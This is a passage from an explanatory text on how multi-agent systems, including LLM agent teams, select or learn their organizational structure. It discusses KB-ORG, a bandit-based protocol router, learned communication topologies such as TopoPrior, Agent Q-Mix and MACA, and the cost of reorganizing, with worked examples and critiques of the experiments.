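| 100 | 3 seconds | Messages | Nine managers under two upper managers, who coordinate as equals |

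The first design closely matches the one people had built by hand for the radar network described earlier. It has six sensors per manager, within the range that worked best for that network.

The structure changes with the conditions, as the domain explanation predicts. But Sims and colleagues didn't run the four designs against alternatives, and some of the changes follow directly from the rules they supplied. For example, the upper manager in the third design comes from a rule that favors another level of management when time is short. The program can therefore be used to work out what its designers' beliefs imply, but not to test whether they are true.

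One change doesn't even follow from the stated formula. KB-ORG compares designs by

w₁ × (1 − share of bandwidth used) + w₂ × (1 − average load),

where the weights w₁ and w₂ express how much messages and processing matter. Moving a duty from a busy agent to an idle one leaves the average load the same and adds messages. Taken literally, the formula would never favor the second design over the first. The claim that KB-ORG searches far less than ODML is also an argument and not a measurement, because the two programs describe agents too differently to run on the same problem.

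### How a selector learns

A program can also learn which structure to use from its results. Chen, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Toward an Organizational Science of Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, built such a selector for language-model agents. They first separated two things that most agent software combines. The organization states which roles exist, which model fills each role, how members coordinate and who is accountable for the result. The protocol is the procedure that turns the members' work into one answer, such as a vote or a debate. Their selector, which they call a router, keeps the organization fixed and chooses a protocol for each task:

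1. It describes the task with seven numbers, a constant and six features such as its length, the number of questions and whether it contains code.
2. It estimates the reward of each protocol by multiplying these numbers by weights it has learned for that protocol and adding the results.
3. It adds a bonus for protocols it has rarely tried on similar tasks, and picks the highest total.
4. It runs the protocol, measures the reward (the quality of the answer minus a charge for model calls), and updates that protocol's weights.

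Suppose the transport ministry's questions all look alike to such a selector, which has to choose between a hierarchy and a team. After n attempts with a total reward of S, each structure's score is

S/(n + 1) + 0.6/√(n + 1),

where 0.6 is the exploration setting that Chen and colleagues used. If the hierarchy has averaged 0.64 over 15 attempts, it scores 0.60 + 0.15 = 0.75. If the team has also averaged 0.64 but over only 3 attempts, it scores 0.48 + 0.30 = 0.78, so the selector tries the team. If the team then earns only 0.4, its score falls to 0.73 and the next question goes to the hierarchy. Without the bonus, the selector would have chosen the hierarchy every time and learned nothing more about the team.

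### The router's controlled test

Chen and colleagues tested the router on 400 simulated tasks of five kinds, without using any language models. For each kind of task and each protocol, they set an average quality based on earlier studies and added a little random variation. Debate was best for reasoning, for example, and Reflexion for code. The table shows the cost of model calls and the average reward.

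| Choice | How it works | Charge | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting | Agents answer separately and the most common answer wins | 0.10 | 0.629 |
| Mixture-of-Agents | Agents propose answers and a coordinator combines them | 0.15 | 0.669 |
| Blender | The system ranks the answers and one agent merges the best | 0.15 | 0.652 |
| Reflexion | An agent criticizes its own attempt and tries again | 0.20 | 0.621 |
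| Plan-and-execute | Agents split the task into steps and carry them out | 0.25 | 0.550 |
| Debate | Agents criticize one another's answers and revise their own | 0.30 | 0.519 |
| Router | Picks one of the six for each task | Varies | **0.708** |

The router beat all six fixed protocols, and over the last 50 tasks it picked the best protocol 82 percent of the time. A perfect chooser would have scored 0.754. A version without access to the task's features scored 0.628, about the same as always using the voting protocol, so the gain came from recognizing the kind of task.

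Before the penalty for model calls, five of the protocols had almost the same average quality, between 0.80 and 0.82, and voting had 0.73. The order of those five therefore depends mainly on the size of the penalty the researchers chose. With a penalty one-third as large, the router's accuracy fell to 70 percent.

The simulation was also much less noisy than real tasks, with random variation that had a standard deviation of only 0.03. If a real system answers 80 percent of questions correctly and scores 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the standard deviation is 0.4. Estimating the average score equally precisely then takes about 180 times as many tasks. The test shows that the router can find a clear pattern that the researchers put in the simulation, but not that real tasks contain one.

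Chen and colleagues also ran the router with real models, but only on 18 tasks and then on 20. In both runs the router mostly used one cheap protocol, and they didn't compare it with a fixed choice of protocol. In a separate comparison on ten mathematics problems, voting solved six, although they had recommended it for such problems. Debate, plan-and-execute and the best single model each solved nine. Every protocol they tried on ten coding tasks solved all of them, so a router had no difference in quality to learn.

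### An expected effect that didn't hold

In the router's test, the organization stayed the same. To test its effect, Chen and colleagues ran three ready-made organizations on ten mathematics problems. One used the team roles of the management researcher Meredith Belbin, one was a loose "adhocracy", and one copied the ministries of Tang China. Each solved five to seven problems with voting and seven to nine with debate. The Tang organization was worst with voting and best with debate. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that the organization matters independently of the protocol.

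Their next experiment casts doubt on this. They took the Belbin team and changed only whether the chair, the critic or nobody was labeled "accountable". Voting and debate ignore this label, so the three versions were identical in practice. Yet in a single run, the best and worst versions differed by an average of 17 percentage points, while the three organizations had differed by at most 20. Averaged over three runs, the identical versions came within 4 points of one another.

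The Blender protocol does use the label, because the accountable agent writes the final answer. When the label moved from the chair to the critic, DeepSeek wrote the answer instead of GLM-5.2. In Mixture-of-Agents, the chair writes the answer whoever has the label. Chen and colleagues therefore predicted that moving the label would affect only Blender. On HotpotQA, Blender did better in every run when the critic had the label, by 8 points on average in one set of three runs and 14 in another. The Mixture-of-Agents versions differed by similar amounts, but which version did better changed from run to run.

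The model that did better alone was not always the better writer. It was the better writer on all three sets of questions in one run, but on only one set in each of the other two. On HotpotQA, GLM-5.2 scored slightly higher alone (53 against 50 percent), but Blender did much better with DeepSeek as the writer (48 against 34). The pattern changed again when different models filled the roles. Chen and colleagues conclude that designers can't predict the best place for accountability and have to test it for each set of models. We would expect this if much of the variety comes from unsettled details.

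The result also shows a flaw in the separation of organization from protocol. Chen and colleagues argue that any organization works with any protocol because a protocol is never told who is accountable. But Blender is told, and it is the only protocol for which accountability had a consistent effect. A designer can change the organization or the protocol without rewriting the other, but the effect of each still depends on the other.

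### Do learned topologies carry over?

Other systems learn the communication graph itself. *Learning Transferable Topology Priors for Multi-Agent LLM Collaboration Across Domains* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes TopoPrior, which learns from graphs that an existing method produced for training questions. It uses the text of a new question to propose which experts should take part and who should send messages to whom. Another method then refines this graph instead of building one from scratch.

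On MMLU, a knowledge test divided here into seven domains, TopoPrior improved all four refinement methods tested with Llama 3 8B. The best, ARG-Designer, rose from 65.6 to 68.5 percent correct and used 40 percent fewer tokens to answer, excluding training.

Zhang and colleagues then tested the system on art and military questions, which were not among the training domains, and report gains there too. The system treated art questions as similar to those in humanities and history. The gains fit the domain explanation, since a pattern learned in some domains helped in others, but they could also appear if one graph were a good starting point for almost any question. Comparing TopoPrior with a version that starts every question from the same good graph would separate the two possibilities. A map of the system's internal representations shows the seven domains in fairly distinct clusters, but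 these representations also include the question's text, so the clusters could appear even if every domain used the same graph.

The gains also depended on the training graphs. With ARG-Designer, only the best ones led to a higher score than starting from scratch.

| Graphs that TopoPrior learned from | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None (ARG-Designer alone) | 65.6% |
| From the full graph-building method | 68.5% |
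| From the same method, stopped halfway | 64.3% |
| From fixed templates for each domain | 62.1% |
| Random | 60.3% |

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Q-Mix*, let each agent decide how to communicate. In every round, it chooses one of six actions:

- working alone
- sending its message to everyone
- asking one other agent
- collecting everyone's results
- passing its work to the next agent for checking
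- debating with one partner

The choices together determine the graph. Training rewarded correct answers and penalized tokens, and used only 15 examples each from coding, reasoning and mathematics.

On seven new sets of questions, the agents averaged 72.7 percent with GPT-OSS-120B, 4.1 points ahead of the best rival, the AutoGen framework. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, they averaged 66.9 percent, 2.0 points ahead of the best rival. All seven sets belonged to the three fields used in training. Jiang and colleagues had built a separate team for each field and set the number of rounds by hand, so the system never had to recognize an unfamiliar kind of task. On 250 questions from the broader Humanity's Last Exam, its lead of 20.8 to 19.2 percent was a difference of four questions.

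Another system, MACA, learns a graph of plausible interactions and then picks the next agent step by step. In *Multi-Agent Coordination Adaptation via Structure-Guided Orchestration*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) removed each part in turn. Without the learned graph, accuracy fell by 15 points on science questions and 14 on hard arithmetic. Without the learned step-by-step choices, it fell by only about 2 points on each, but token use rose by 27 and 11 percent. The graph, which is settled before the system starts, therefore contributed more to accuracy than the choices made during the run.

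On the hard arithmetic, Li and colleagues also tested a single agent that made five attempts at each question and took the most common answer. It scored 40.4 percent with about 1,640 tokens per question, while MACA scored 50.3 percent with about 1,600. They acknowledge they haven't shown whether MACA works beyond fairly structured tests or without a carefully prepared set of agents.

### When switching pays

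The router in the simulation could change protocols between tasks for free. In a system that runs for a long time, agents have to hand over unfinished work, receive new instructions and find out whom to ask for what. Suppose a reorganization costs 1.5, in units where a perfect answer is worth 1, and the new structure earns 0.06 more per task. The change pays for itself after

1.5 / 0.06 = 25 tasks.

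If the old conditions return and the system has to change back, it loses 1.5 twice, so the new conditions must last at least 50 tasks to make up for the loss.

Even a small penalty per switch matters when a program switches often. The router switched protocols on about three tasks in four, judging by how often it used each one. It scored 0.039 more per task than Mixture-of-Agents, the best fixed choice. A penalty of about 0.05 per switch would have canceled this lead.

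The system must also notice that the other structure is better. With right-or-wrong scores and a success rate of around 80 percent, it takes about 360 tasks with each structure to distinguish a 0.06 difference in success rate from chance. A reorganization whose benefits outweigh the effort of switching after 25 tasks may therefore take hundreds of tasks to justify from results alone. Running both structures on the same tasks reduces this number, but then the system does the work twice. Designers therefore have reason to use signals that a program can measure directly, such as the workload that made Ishida's agents split. They can also set the load at which agents split well above the load at which they merge, so that small fluctuations don't cause constant reorganization.

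### Keeping several structures at once

A compound organization combines structures, so it doesn't need to switch between them. KB-ORG designed one for a set of radar sensors. Scanning for new vehicles never stops, so a permanent hierarchy handles it. Nobody can know in advance which sensors will track a particular vehicle, so the design reserves some of the sensors' capacity for temporary teams that form when a vehicle appears.

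Maintaining a second structure also adds overhead. Suppose conditions alternate between two phases of T tasks each, and a different structure is better by 0.06 per task in each phase. A system that always keeps the same structure loses 0.03 per task on average, while a system that reorganizes at every change loses 1.5/T per task. If keeping both structures ready loses 0.02 per task, it is the best option until T reaches 75 tasks, after which reorganizing is better. A designer who knows roughly how long conditions last can therefore choose between a compound organization and switching before building either.

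The comparison assumes that the two structures don't interfere. Two sets of managers may try to use the same agent at the same time, as the track managers did, and resolving these conflicts adds overhead. Combining structures doesn't guarantee a better result, since the hybrid that Kim and colleagues tested didn't come first on any benchmark.

### Is a selector one model that fits all?

The surveys claim that no particular form, such as the hierarchy or the market, suits every task, and a program that keeps switching between forms supports that claim. If the program always chose the right structure, one could call the program and its list of structures a single organization that suits every task. This is true only in the weak sense that any set of rules, such as "use a hierarchy when communication must be limited", can count as one larger rule.

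A selector isn't always the best choice either. It has to use some tasks to try structures that turn out to be worse, and it sometimes picks the wrong structure for a task. In a domain where one structure is always best, using that structure every time works better than a selector. In the simulation, for example, a system that handled only factual questions would have done best by always voting.

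The selection itself can also be central or distributed, and experiments haven't settled which is better. The router is a central authority, so the whole system depends on it. In Agent Q-Mix, each agent chooses for itself, as agents in a market do. When Fradkin and Krishnan compared bidding with a central router, which did better depended on which run of the market they counted.

A selector can also choose only from the options it has. KB-ORG had four coordination roles, Chen and colleagues' router had six protocols, and Agent Q-Mix had six actions. None of them could have chosen an auction for scarce sensors unless a person had first added auctions to its options.
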